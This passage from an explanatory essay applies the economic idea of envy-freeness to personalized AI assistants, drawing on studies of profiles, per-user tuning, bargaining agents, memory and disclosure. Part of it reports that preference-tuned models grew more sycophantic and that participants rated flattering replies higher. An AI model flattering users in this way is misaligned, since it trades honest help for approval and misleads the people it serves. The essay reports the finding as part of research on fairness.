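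Fang and colleagues tried to train the models to ignore irrelevant profiles. They used 500 examples in which the better answer noted that the user's background made no difference. Before training, Gemma 2 2B scored 5.5 points higher for advantaged users; afterward, it scored 2.3 points lower for them, while its score on the emotional test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models also became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points. That side effect is awkward because a user who asks for blunt criticism needs a model that does what she asked.

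### Would the user rather have the other reply?

These experiments show that a sign of who is asking can change the reply. When a question has a known answer, they also show that some of the changes are errors, which Ruth presumably doesn't want. For other questions, a difference between replies doesn't show that one user would envy the other's. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome the differences it found and others might not. If Ruth likes stories with female heroes, she benefits from ChatGPT's tendency to include more of them for users with women's names, and she would be worse off with Omar's stories.

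*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about recommendations. Many audits change a user's gender or age and measure how much the recommendations change, but the change may reflect a real difference in what people like. Other audits estimate how much each user benefits, which is closer to the envy test, but their results depend on how accurate the estimates are.

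An audit can also find no difference between groups even when many of their members envy someone else's response. Suppose half the women and half the men want technical explanations, and the assistant gives them to exactly the people who don't want them. Both groups get the same mix, so swapping names changes nothing. But Ruth, who wanted the chemistry, would prefer the response that went to Omar, who wanted the short version.

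To find out whether users envy one another's assistants, someone has to ask them. The human judges in OpenAI's study read other people's requests and said whether a pair of replies reflected a harmful stereotype, not which reply they would want. *UXBench Pro* used real users' choices between two replies, but neither reply came from another person's assistant. In the relationship-advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the participants themselves rated the chatbot, but none got a version with another participant's profile, which would have come much closer to the envy test.

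*PRIME* and *Less Is Personal*, described earlier, swapped in another person's profile and measured how well a model then predicted people's choices or writing. A profile that makes those predictions worse can still produce a reply that the user likes better.

An experiment to detect envy would show Ruth replies based on her own profile, someone else's profile and no profile, in random order and without labels. The replies based on no profile are needed to interpret the other two kinds. The table shows average ratings she might give.

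| | Own profile | Omar's profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Case 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Case 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

In case 1, tailoring works. In case 2, Ruth doesn't envy Omar, but her own profile makes her replies worse. In case 3, she prefers Omar's version only because his profile has no effect on her requests. The flattery, for example, largely disappears when the profile describes somebody else. Only case 4 suggests that something in Omar's profile, perhaps an instruction to be candid, improves the replies, and that Ruth has reason to complain about not getting the same.

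Differences as small as those in OpenAI's study would be hard to test this way, because an auditor needs more than 1,000 choices to tell a 53% preference for one version from an even split. If she collected each choice from a different woman comparing one pair of replies, she would learn whether women on average prefer the replies to men's names, but not whether Ruth does.

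## Comparing the underlying models

The experiments with names and profiles kept the model fixed and changed what it knew about the user. The comparison can also run the other way. Ruth keeps her requests, memory and custom instructions, and the auditor sends them to the model that serves Omar. Her bundle is then θ_Ruth, the trained weights behind her answers. The value of any weights θ to user i is

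V_i(θ) = Σ_x q_i(x) Σ_y p(y | x, s_i, θ) u_i(x, y),

and the arrangement is envy-free if V_i(θ_i) ≥ V_i(θ_j) for every pair of users.

Comparing the underlying models is simpler than swapping response policies. The whole user state stays with Ruth, so nobody has to decide whether "is anxious" is a fact or an instruction. But the test can't detect unfairness in the user state. If a provider uses the same weights for everyone, nobody can envy anyone else's model, even if Ruth's user state includes an instruction to be curt with her.

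### From groups to individual users

Computer scientists first made this comparison between groups of people, using classifiers, which are much simpler models that sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, considered systems with a separate classifier for each group. Let B_z(θ) be the share of group z that would get the favourable decision from classifier θ. The system offers *preferred treatment* if

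B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′)

for every pair of groups z and z′. Suppose a bank has one classifier for men and another for women. In the comparison, the women keep their own incomes and repayment records, and only the classifier changes. The bank passes if neither group would get more loans by claiming to be the other.

In a test on artificial data, separate classifiers for two groups, trained only for accuracy, were right 87% of the time. The first group got a favourable decision in 16% of cases and would have got one in 20% with the other group's classifier. Adding preferred treatment as a condition on training raised the first group's rate to 20%, compared with 17% under the other classifier, and accuracy stayed at 87%. The other group's rate was 84%, so outcomes remained very unequal, but neither group would have gained from the other's classifier. A single classifier that had to give both groups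 equal rates was right only 57% of the time.

Zafar and colleagues point out that a group's preference may not be shared by each of its members. Counting favourable decisions also suits some decisions better than others. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, even if a clean bill of health would be more welcome. For this reason, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, compared error rates. They also added a comparison with a pooled model, which learns from everyone's data and ignores group membership. If R_z(h) is the error rate of model h for group z, h_z is the group's own model and h_0 is the pooled one, they require

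R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) and R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′).

The condition about the pooled model is called rationality, and the condition about other groups' models is called envy-freeness. For an assistant, the two conditions would mean that Ruth has no reason to ask for the default model or for Omar's.

In one of their examples, a model trained on pooled data from two groups is less accurate for the smaller group than a separate model would be. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the features that predict a positive result in one group predict a negative result in the other. The pooled model follows the pattern in A because A has four more people, so it is wrong for 33% of A and 67% of B. Requiring equal accuracy for both groups makes it wrong for half of each. With separate models, both groups have an error rate of 33%.

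Yet the pooled model satisfies both rationality and envy-freeness if everyone uses it, because B then has no other model to prefer. These conditions limit how a provider may use separate models, but they don't require it to build any. Ustun and colleagues base that requirement on the medical ethics principle that one should do the best one can for each patient.

Separate models can also do harm, since each one learns from fewer examples. Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group has at least

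n_z = [64 ln |H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)] / ε_z²

examples. Here |H| is the number of models that the training can choose among, |Z| is the number of groups, and ε_z is the smallest advantage that the group's own model showed over the alternatives in the training data. With 12 groups, 1,000 possible models, δ = 0.05 and an advantage of ten percentage points, each group needs about 48,000 examples. Halving the advantage quadruples the number. The formula is cautious, and in practice much smaller groups passed. In data on sleep apnoea, with about 3,000 patients in six groups, separate models raised one group's accuracy by 30.8 points over the pooled model and caused no detectable envy.

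To look for envy, the researchers gave each group every other group's classifier and recorded how accuracy changed for that group. They tested 12 groups in income data, defined by gender, immigration status and marital status. Their own method used nine classifiers and left no statistically significant envy. When they split people only by gender, using the training method of Zafar and colleagues, some of the smaller groups would have done better with the other gender's classifier. A provider that compares only men with women could miss this. The researchers also assumed there was no envy unless the data showed some, which makes their test easy to pass when a group has few members.

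*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes the classifier itself as the resource that people compare in this line of work. Its approach doesn't require knowing which group each person belongs to, which helps with assistants because their providers often don't know. One could also treat every user as a group of one, but the shortage of examples would then be severe.

### How two users come to have different models

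The most visible cause is the user's plan. As described at the start, ChatGPT's free users get a different model from its subscribers. Claude seems to have a similar divide. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and tbreak found it listed for the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans but found no statement about the free plan.

Suppose Ruth has a free plan and would be better served by the model that Omar gets for $200 a month. Under the definition above, she envies him. The provider may reply that this ignores the price. Anyone can buy either plan, and if Omar's model is worth only $60 a month to Ruth, she wouldn't want it at $200. This is the argument about choosing from a common menu. But Ruth may value the model at only $60 because she can't spare more, however useful it would be to her. Dworkin's islanders bid with equal numbers of shells, while subscribers have unequal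 incomes. An auditor can report whether Ruth envies Omar with and without the price included, but can't settle whether Ruth's budget was fair. The menu argument also doesn't apply to employees whose company chooses the model for them.

The model that responds can also change from one request to the next. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, automatically sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

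Suppose Ruth studies bacteria, Omar bakes, and both use Fable 5. The software sends many of her questions to Opus 4.8 and hardly any of his. Comparing the weights that answered each of them last month would make her seem to have reason for envy, even though the software would also send those questions to Opus 4.8 if she asked them from Omar's account. With automatic routing, then, the bundle has to be the rule that picks a model for each request, and Ruth can envy Omar only if his account has a different rule. She may still think the rule is too cautious about biology, but that would be a complaint about the provider's policy for everyone.

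### An embedding for each user

A provider could also train weights for each person. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an efficient way to do this, called P-RLHF. Ordinary preference training collects people's choices between pairs of replies and fits one model to all of them. Li and colleagues prove that this amounts to a vote. If 70% of people prefer the long reply to a request and 30% prefer the short one, the model assigns everyone a 0.7 probability of preferring the long reply. That is 0.3 too low for the majority and 0.7 too high for the minority.

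P-RLHF keeps one shared model but gives each user an embedding, and it works as follows.

1. The developer collects records of a request x, the reply y₁ that a user preferred, the reply y₂ that she rejected, and her identifier u.
2. Each identifier gets a short block of numbers, in the format that the model uses internally for pieces of text. In the main experiments, the block is as long as ten pieces. The software puts it in front of the request, where it works like ten invisible words.
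3. Training adjusts the embeddings and the shared weights together, so that the preferred reply becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable than under the original model.
4. Training also uses the same records with a generic embedding in place of the user's own. New users get the generic embedding.

For one record, let π₀ be the original model and π the new one. The margin in favour of the preferred reply is

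m(u) = β [ log(π(y₁ | x, u)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x, u)/π₀(y₂ | x)) ],

and training minimizes the average of

−α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(0)).

The function σ turns a margin into a probability between 0 and 1, and m(0) is the margin with the generic embedding. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Training would use only the individual embeddings if α were 1, and only the generic one if α were 0.

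One version deals with the shortage of data by building every embedding from K shared components v₁ to v_K, in proportions particular to each user:

e_i = w_i1 v₁ + … + w_iK v_K.

Ruth only has to supply her proportions, because everyone's choices help to shape the components.

In one experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, Li and colleagues replaced the choices of ten annotators with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary, and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and blank ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count the blank summaries as correct, since the shortest possible summary has no words. But a real person who likes short summaries would prefer almost any other user's model. An embedding can therefore fit a user's recorded choices perfectly and still leave her envious, if those choices capture only part of what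 she wants.

### What 530 people preferred

Li and colleagues mostly relied on GPT-4 models to judge the results. In May 2026, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, reported a test with the people whose preferences had trained the models. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated replies from various assistants, about 46 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to try four models without knowing which was which:

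- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its developer released it (the base model)
- the same model after further training on everyone's ratings together (pooled tuning)
- the same model after P-RLHF, with the participant's own embedding (individual tuning)
- an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt (prompting)

Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about a controversial topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw the replies from all four models side by side and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

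| Model | Favourite opening reply | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both kinds of tuning clearly beat the base model, but individual tuning added little to pooled tuning. The individual model was rated 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant gap. The gap in opening choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the terms used by Ustun and colleagues, comparing the individual model with the pooled one is a test of rationality, and on average the individual model passed narrowly. The average doesn't show how many participants would have been better off with the pooled model.

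Kirk and colleagues warn that prompting's poor result may not apply to commercial assistants, because their study used small models and simple prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest replies, and an extra 100 characters in the opening reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, individual tuning kept a significant advantage over the base model, while pooled tuning lost much of its advantage.

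Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. On a scale from 1 to 10, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, sycophancy was 0.50 points higher in the two tuned models than in the others. Participants rewarded it. For replies of equal length with the same scores on the other traits, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. (Whether such preferences should count is a problem for the envy test under every definition.)

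No participant tried a model tuned for another participant, so the experiment did not measure envy. The small gap between individual and pooled tuning doesn't rule envy out. Since people favoured longer replies, the embedding of someone who had consistently chosen long ones might have pleased many others more than their own did. A fifth panel in the interface could have tested this, because letting Ruth try Omar's model only requires replacing her identifier with his. With about 2,000 rounds of conversation, the researchers could probably have detected average envy of a point or two, but four rounds per person would be far too few to show whether Ruth envied Omar.

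Simulated users would not be a good substitute for real participants. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Although the conversations were shown in random order, GPT-4o ranked the first one it saw as the best in 33.8% of cases and the last one in 15.0%.

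### When the models bargain with each other

A better model can affect other people when it acts on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then haggled without human involvement.

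Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference until they had completed a survey. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The design comes close to changing only the model, because each person kept the same goods and instructions across runs.

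Opus users closed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. Opus also got higher prices, averaging $3.64 more than Haiku on the 44 items that each model sold in a different mixed run. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Across all four runs, where the median price was only $12, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. In this market, swapping handling instructions would have revealed much less than swapping models.

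Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also saw what they had bought and sold in each run and ranked the results. These rankings are more informative, because strong opinions in both directions can also average out near the middle. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

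If people had no preference between the models, a split that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.345). The result is therefore consistent with no envy or with a fair amount of it. If six people in ten preferred the Opus result, an experiment would need roughly 170 to 200 participants to be likely to detect that preference. People may also have cared less about a few dollars than about which things they ended up with, such as the snowboard one agent bought its owner, which was identical to the one he already had.

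Bargaining also changes what the envy test should compare. Suppose Ruth is selling Omar a lamp that would cost $20 if both used Haiku. Applying Anthropic's two estimates gives these prices:

| | Omar buys with Haiku | Omar buys with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sells with Haiku | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Ruth sells with Opus | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If Ruth has Haiku and Omar has Opus, the lamp costs $17.55. Ruth gains $2.68 if she gets Opus too, but $5.13 if they exchange models, because part of what she wants in a negotiation is for Omar to have the weaker model. For written answers, the two changes are equally good for her, since the reply she gets from Opus is the same whether or not Omar keeps it. If the provider gives everyone Opus, nobody envies anyone, but the price is almost the same as when everyone had Haiku.

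However, the gains from having a better model come only partly at other people's expense. If Opus finds trades that Haiku would have missed, both the buyer and the seller may benefit. Some of the extra deals were probably trades like these, but Opus agents may have won others by reaching a popular item first.

### What counts as part of the model

A provider can store a user's history in weights or in text, and swapping the underlying model affects the two very differently. Deng (2026) compared them in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*. For the weights, Deng trained an adapter for each user, which is a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. For the text, software looked up relevant passages of the user's history and put them in the prompt. The tests used 50 short-fiction writers for writing style and 50 invented users for facts.

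| Test | Adapter | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each piece of the author's own writing, relative to no history | 1.60 times | 1.06 times |
| Recalled a fact that was in the history | 73.7% | 35.3% |
| Recognized that a fact was not in the history | 8.7% | 99.0% |

The model with an adapter usually made something up when asked whether a user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, partly because only the other version had an instruction to admit when it found nothing. With the same instruction, the adapter version recognized missing facts 53.3% of the time.

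The evidence is limited. Deng is a single independent researcher who used small models, and he reports the adapter's recall as 56.3% in his introduction but 73.7% in his table. On Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage in writing style almost disappeared. But the envy test still has a problem even if the sizes of these effects are wrong.

Suppose the provider keeps Omar's history in an adapter and Ruth's in text. If the auditor gives Ruth his weights, she gets an assistant that imitates his style and may respond as if she were an accountant. She rejects it because it is fitted to him, which was also the problem when his whole response policy gave her a useless cover letter. She might want an adapter of her own instead. If the provider moved Omar's history into text, both users would have the same weights, so the arrangement would pass automatically, whatever either of them thought of the replies.

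The auditor can't simply remove Omar's facts from his adapter. When Deng switched off part of the adapters' weights, recognition of missing facts rose by 33 percentage points, but recall of facts in the history fell by 20, so the same weights affected both. A better comparison would give Ruth a model built from her own history by the method the provider used for Omar. This would require none of his data and would be practical for small models, since Deng's experiments took about 14 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

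Safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as saying Mythos is available only through its trusted access programs, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

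If Ruth has Fable 5.1 and Omar has Mythos 5.1, the weights are the same, so by the strict definition she can't envy his model, even though he may get help with an experiment on bacteria that she is refused. The result also depends on how the software limits her. If it blocks her request, her weights are still the same as Omar's, but if it passes the request to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did, different weights produce her answer and the test can detect envy.

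It seems better to count the safeguards as part of what she received, and to report separately what happens when only the weights change. Most users would still not envy Omar, because they never ask about anything the safeguards block. Some of those who did envy him would be people who want to break into a bank's computers, and Anthropic can easily justify refusing them. Refusing a vaccine researcher in Dubai would be harder to justify. tbreak reported that Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organizations at its release, so her location might exclude her even if her work would qualify.

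## Comparing memory and settings

Omar's model has the same weights as Ruth's, so his permission to use Mythos 5.1 belongs to his account. Memory, custom instructions and the switches that control them also belong to accounts. The fourth candidate for Ruth's bundle is s_Ruth, which is everything the assistant holds about her, together with the controls that she and others have over it.

The earlier swap of handling instructions took each person's instructions as given. Once the controls are part of the bundle, it also matters how the instructions got there and whether Ruth could change them. Let U_i(s) be the value to user i of the replies she would get with user state s, keeping her own requests and model. Let c_i(s) be what it would cost her to change her present state to s, in effort and in anything she has to reveal. If she knows about user j's state, is allowed to adopt it and still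 keeps her own, then

U_i(s_j) − U_i(s_i) ≤ c_i(s_j).

When copying his settings takes no effort, the right-hand side is 0 and she has no envy, as in the argument about choosing from a common menu. When copying takes some effort, she may envy him by up to that amount. Greater envy suggests that she doesn't know about his settings or can't have them.

### Who chose the setting

| How the setting came about | Example | Can Ruth get Omar's version? |
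|---|---|---|
| The user chose it | Omar picks the Cynical personality | Yes, in seconds, if she knows about it and her plan includes it |
| The business deploying the assistant imposed it | Ruth's employer leaves memory off | Only if the employer agrees |
| The software inferred it | Ruth gets short replies after a few hurried evenings | Only if she notices that something has changed |

Settings that users choose cause the least trouble. If Ruth would prefer Omar's cynical replies to her efficient ones, she can switch. She may still object to the options she is offered, for instance because only paying users can have Claude search their past chats, or to what those options leave out. Omar might have spent months refining custom instructions that make the assistant attack the weakest step of an argument first. Ruth could paste them into her own account in a minute, but she has never seen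 them. Even if she picks the same personality as Omar, she may not get the same kind of replies, because in ChatGPT a saved memory that asks for serious answers can override that choice.

Ruth may envy other users because of an imposed setting that she can't change. If her employer has turned off memory in the assistant she uses at work, she has to complain to the employer. A hospital might reply that it wants to keep patients' details out of memory. A bank would find it harder to justify a system prompt that allowed frank advice for customers with large balances and a cautious script for everyone else, particularly as neither group could see the prompt.

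Identical menus don't solve the problem when a setting is inferred. Ruth can change the length of her answers with one click, just as Omar can, but she doesn't know the software has inferred that she likes short ones, so she has no reason to look for the control. If the assistant shows her the inference and she keeps it, it can reasonably count as her choice. Until then, an auditor should treat it as the provider's decision.

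### When asking is worth the trouble

Even people who can see every control leave most of their preferences unstated. The assistant may then give them what most people would choose, like the meat-heavy dinner plan that was no use to Ruth. Park and colleagues at MIT built a mathematical model of how many questions the assistant should ask before responding.

In the model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences that she hasn't mentioned. There are two types of user. One type starts with "yes" to everything and the other with "no", and each preference then flips with probability p, so few people are entirely typical. The assistant knows how common each type is, but not which type it is talking to. It asks about k preferences, guesses the rest and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

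U = n − k − B,

so answering a question costs her as much as one wrong guess.

This example uses eight preferences about a week of dinners, with no flips. Nine in ten users are like Omar, and the rest are like Ruth.

| Questions asked | Omar | Ruth | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

An assistant that maximizes the average asks no questions and gets all of Ruth's dinners wrong. Park and colleagues show that when one type is rare enough, asking no questions can maximize the average at every value of p.

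They also consider an assistant that cares about inequality and maximizes the average of U^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ gives more weight to people who do badly. With γ = ½, the dinner planner in effect compares the average square root of U, which is 2.55 without the question and 2.65 with it, so it asks. In data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, with each question penalized 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess, the best number of questions was four for the plain average, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. This increase depends on the low penalty. When a question is penalized as much as a wrong guess, asking about everything leaves everyone at zero, and a very high γ can reduce the best number to none.

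Memory changes this calculation, though Park and colleagues leave that case for later work. If the assistant stores answers like Ruth's and uses each one for two meal plans, each user loses only half a point per plan to the question, and the average rises to 7.5. Asking is then worthwhile even if the assistant's only goal is a higher average. A user whose employer has turned memory off still loses the full point every time, or isn't asked and gets the dinners that suit the majority.

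### Why memory resists copying

If the provider copied Omar's memory into Ruth's account, the assistant would mistake her for an accountant. She can sensibly envy how well Omar's assistant knows him, but nobody can give her an assistant that knows her equally well, because Omar's memory grew out of things he said over months or years.

Ruth could make up some of the lost time by stating the facts directly. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 memory systems 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people. They expressed each preference in three ways: a user might say outright that pollen gives her hay fever, ask for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing, or talk about windy days and blossom without naming an allergy. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and stores them, later recalled 97.7% of the preferences users had stated, 30.9% of those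 they had mentioned in passing and 52.3% of those they had only implied. An hour of plain statements might replace a good deal of conversation history, but Ruth would have to work out what the assistant needs to know, which Omar never had to do.

Text memories can also move between companies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that wrote out a profile, their preferences on ten topics and 100 recent questions. They could edit the profile, and the researchers then used these memories with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An export like this helps only people who already have a history with one assistant and want to take it to another.

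### Disclosure as a price

Users have to give up some privacy for an assistant to know them well. Say Ruth keeps memory off and values her replies at 6. With a memory as full as Omar's, they would be worth 8 to her, but she would have to tell the company about her health, income and marriage, and she values keeping those private at 3. If the bundle contains only the quality of the replies, she envies Omar by 2. If it also contains the disclosures, his bundle is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her, so she prefers her own.

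This follows Varian's treatment of bread and work. Ruth can complain about Omar's assistant only if she would reveal the same things about herself that he revealed about himself. Without that condition, anyone who refuses to tell the assistant anything would always have a complaint against everyone who did.

The difficulty is that the same disclosure burdens some people much more than others. Omar may have only a sprained ankle to disclose, while Ruth has a diagnosis that could lose her a job, or a violent partner who reads her laptop. The more dangerous her facts are, the more likely she is to stay silent, and the less envy the test records. Varian's definition treats slow workers similarly. The provider also influences the burden. If it kept the assistant's memory of Ruth on her phone, or deleted it after a month, her burden might fall from 3 to 1, and she would accept the exchange.

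When comparing how two users are treated, it seems right to count a user's disclosure of personal information as a burden only if the user understood it and the improvement in responses required it. An auditor can calculate envy, meaning whether one user would prefer another's treatment, with and without counting these disclosures. If counting them makes the envy disappear, she should ask whether the provider could have made the same improvement with less information.

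### Gaining by giving a false answer

Medical prediction models raise the question in a simpler form, because they use a few fixed attributes and their accuracy is measurable. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) set out what people should be able to expect in return for reporting these attributes. They require rationality and envy-freeness, two conditions that Ustun and colleagues had used to compare separate classifiers. Rationality means that people who report their group truthfully can expect predictions at least as accurate as if they had left the answer blank. Envy-freeness means that they can also expect predictions at least as accurate as if they had claimed to belong to another group. Here, a false claim changes only what the patient writes on the form, while her test results and the model stay the same.

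Standard methods often break these conditions. In a screening model for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Men recorded as neither white nor Black would have had an error rate 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race. The most common type of clinical model produced a statistically significant violation for at least one group in four of six datasets.

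An assistant rarely checks what users tell it, so people can also gain by lying to it. In one of the experiments on health questions described earlier, practitioners got fewer refusals than patients. Omar could falsely say he is a nurse and perhaps get the same fuller answer about his father's medicine as a nurse would. The assistant may store the false entry and next month skip a warning that a nurse wouldn't need but Omar might. A carer who tells the truth still gets the less complete answer. When a false fact brings better replies, the provider could consider offering the same treatment openly, perhaps through a setting that asks for doses to be explained in full.

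### The right to say nothing

A patient who gets worse predictions by answering a question honestly could leave it blank, if the system allows it. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) designed systems that let people decide what to report each time they want a prediction. In these systems, reporting more must improve the expected accuracy of a person's predictions, and anyone who reports nothing must do at least as well as with a generic model.

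One of their examples has 101 patients in four groups. The table shows how many wrong predictions each group gets.

| Group | Patients | Generic model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Younger women | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring everyone to report age and sex reduces the errors from 50 to 24, and all 24 affect the older women. If people can choose whether to report, the older women decline and there are no errors. The younger men get the same predictions either way, so there is no reason to collect their age and sex.

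Joren and colleagues assume that each person weighs the benefit of a disclosure against its cost. If r is what she reports, she chooses r to maximize

b_i(r) − c_i(r).

They describe such a system as a market in which people trade personal information for better performance. The system tells people what they would gain, say 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so that they can make an informed trade. One version asks for one attribute at a time, so people can stop when the next one isn't worth sharing. All versions drop questions whose answers don't help.

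Guessing what somebody has declined to report would undo this protection. An older woman who leaves the form blank gets a correct prediction from the generic model, but she gets a wrong one if the software correctly guesses her age and sex and uses the personalized model. If Ruth won't give her age, an assistant could harm her in the same way by inferring it from her writing and tailoring its responses to it. An assistant that lets people opt out should therefore not replace missing facts with inferences.

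The gain would be much harder to quantify for an assistant's replies than for a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. Nobody can tell Ruth that storing her job would improve the replies she gets by 0.2 points. The provider could instead show her pairs of replies to her own requests, one written with the stored facts and one without, and let her judge.

### What people get in return

Unlike the experiments on names and profiles, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made this comparison with real users. For each request, the researchers' software retrieved nine entries from the participant's memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, chosen at random, then wrote one reply with those entries and one without. The participant said which she would prefer to receive. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

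| Condition | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Told to use memory sparingly, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Told to use it whenever possible, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

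The overall result is close to a tie. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap, even if all 821 judgments had come from the ordinary instructions. The differences between models are more striking, and they suggest that a stored fact may help or hurt depending on how the model uses it. The last two rows show that an instruction the user never sees also matters. Ruth and Omar could disclose the same amount and choose the same settings, yet benefit differently because one provider tells the model to use memory more freely than the other does.

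These figures don't measure how often memory helps in ordinary use. From 100 candidate pairs per participant, a language model picked the 15 in which the stored memories made the largest difference. This left out the many requests where memory changes almost nothing. Individual choices were also unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they picked the same side 68% of the time.

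On pairs where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 as a judge chose the reply with memory 67.2% of the time, while the participants chose it 45% of the time. An auditor who used such a judge in place of the participants would tend to conclude that disclosing information gets users better replies, even when users don't think it does.

An assistant can also remember a fact and fail to use it. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, even the best systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. In their example, an assistant stores a user's peanut allergy and then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The systems did worst on health and therapy preferences, which are also among the facts people may be most reluctant to disclose.

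In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants clearly noticed the personalization but did not find the chatbot's replies more useful or appropriate. Among people with the memory version, the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day than in the control group. Over the whole trial, they shared an average of 3.34 details per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group, though this difference fell just short of significance after correction. They did not report more intimate conversations or significantly more regret, and they did not find the chatbot significantly creepier.

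Either disclosing personal information had only minor drawbacks for participants, or they didn't notice the drawbacks. The trial can't show which, and its counts of disclosures were exploratory. It also recruited people who were willing to fill in a long questionnaire about their lives beforehand, so those for whom disclosure has the most serious drawbacks probably never signed up.

After the first session, participants with either personalized version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, even though the memory version had not stored anything yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalize may have caused the difference, in which case an imposed setting, the system prompt, changed how people responded before it had any facts to work with.

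### A policy for each user or one for everybody

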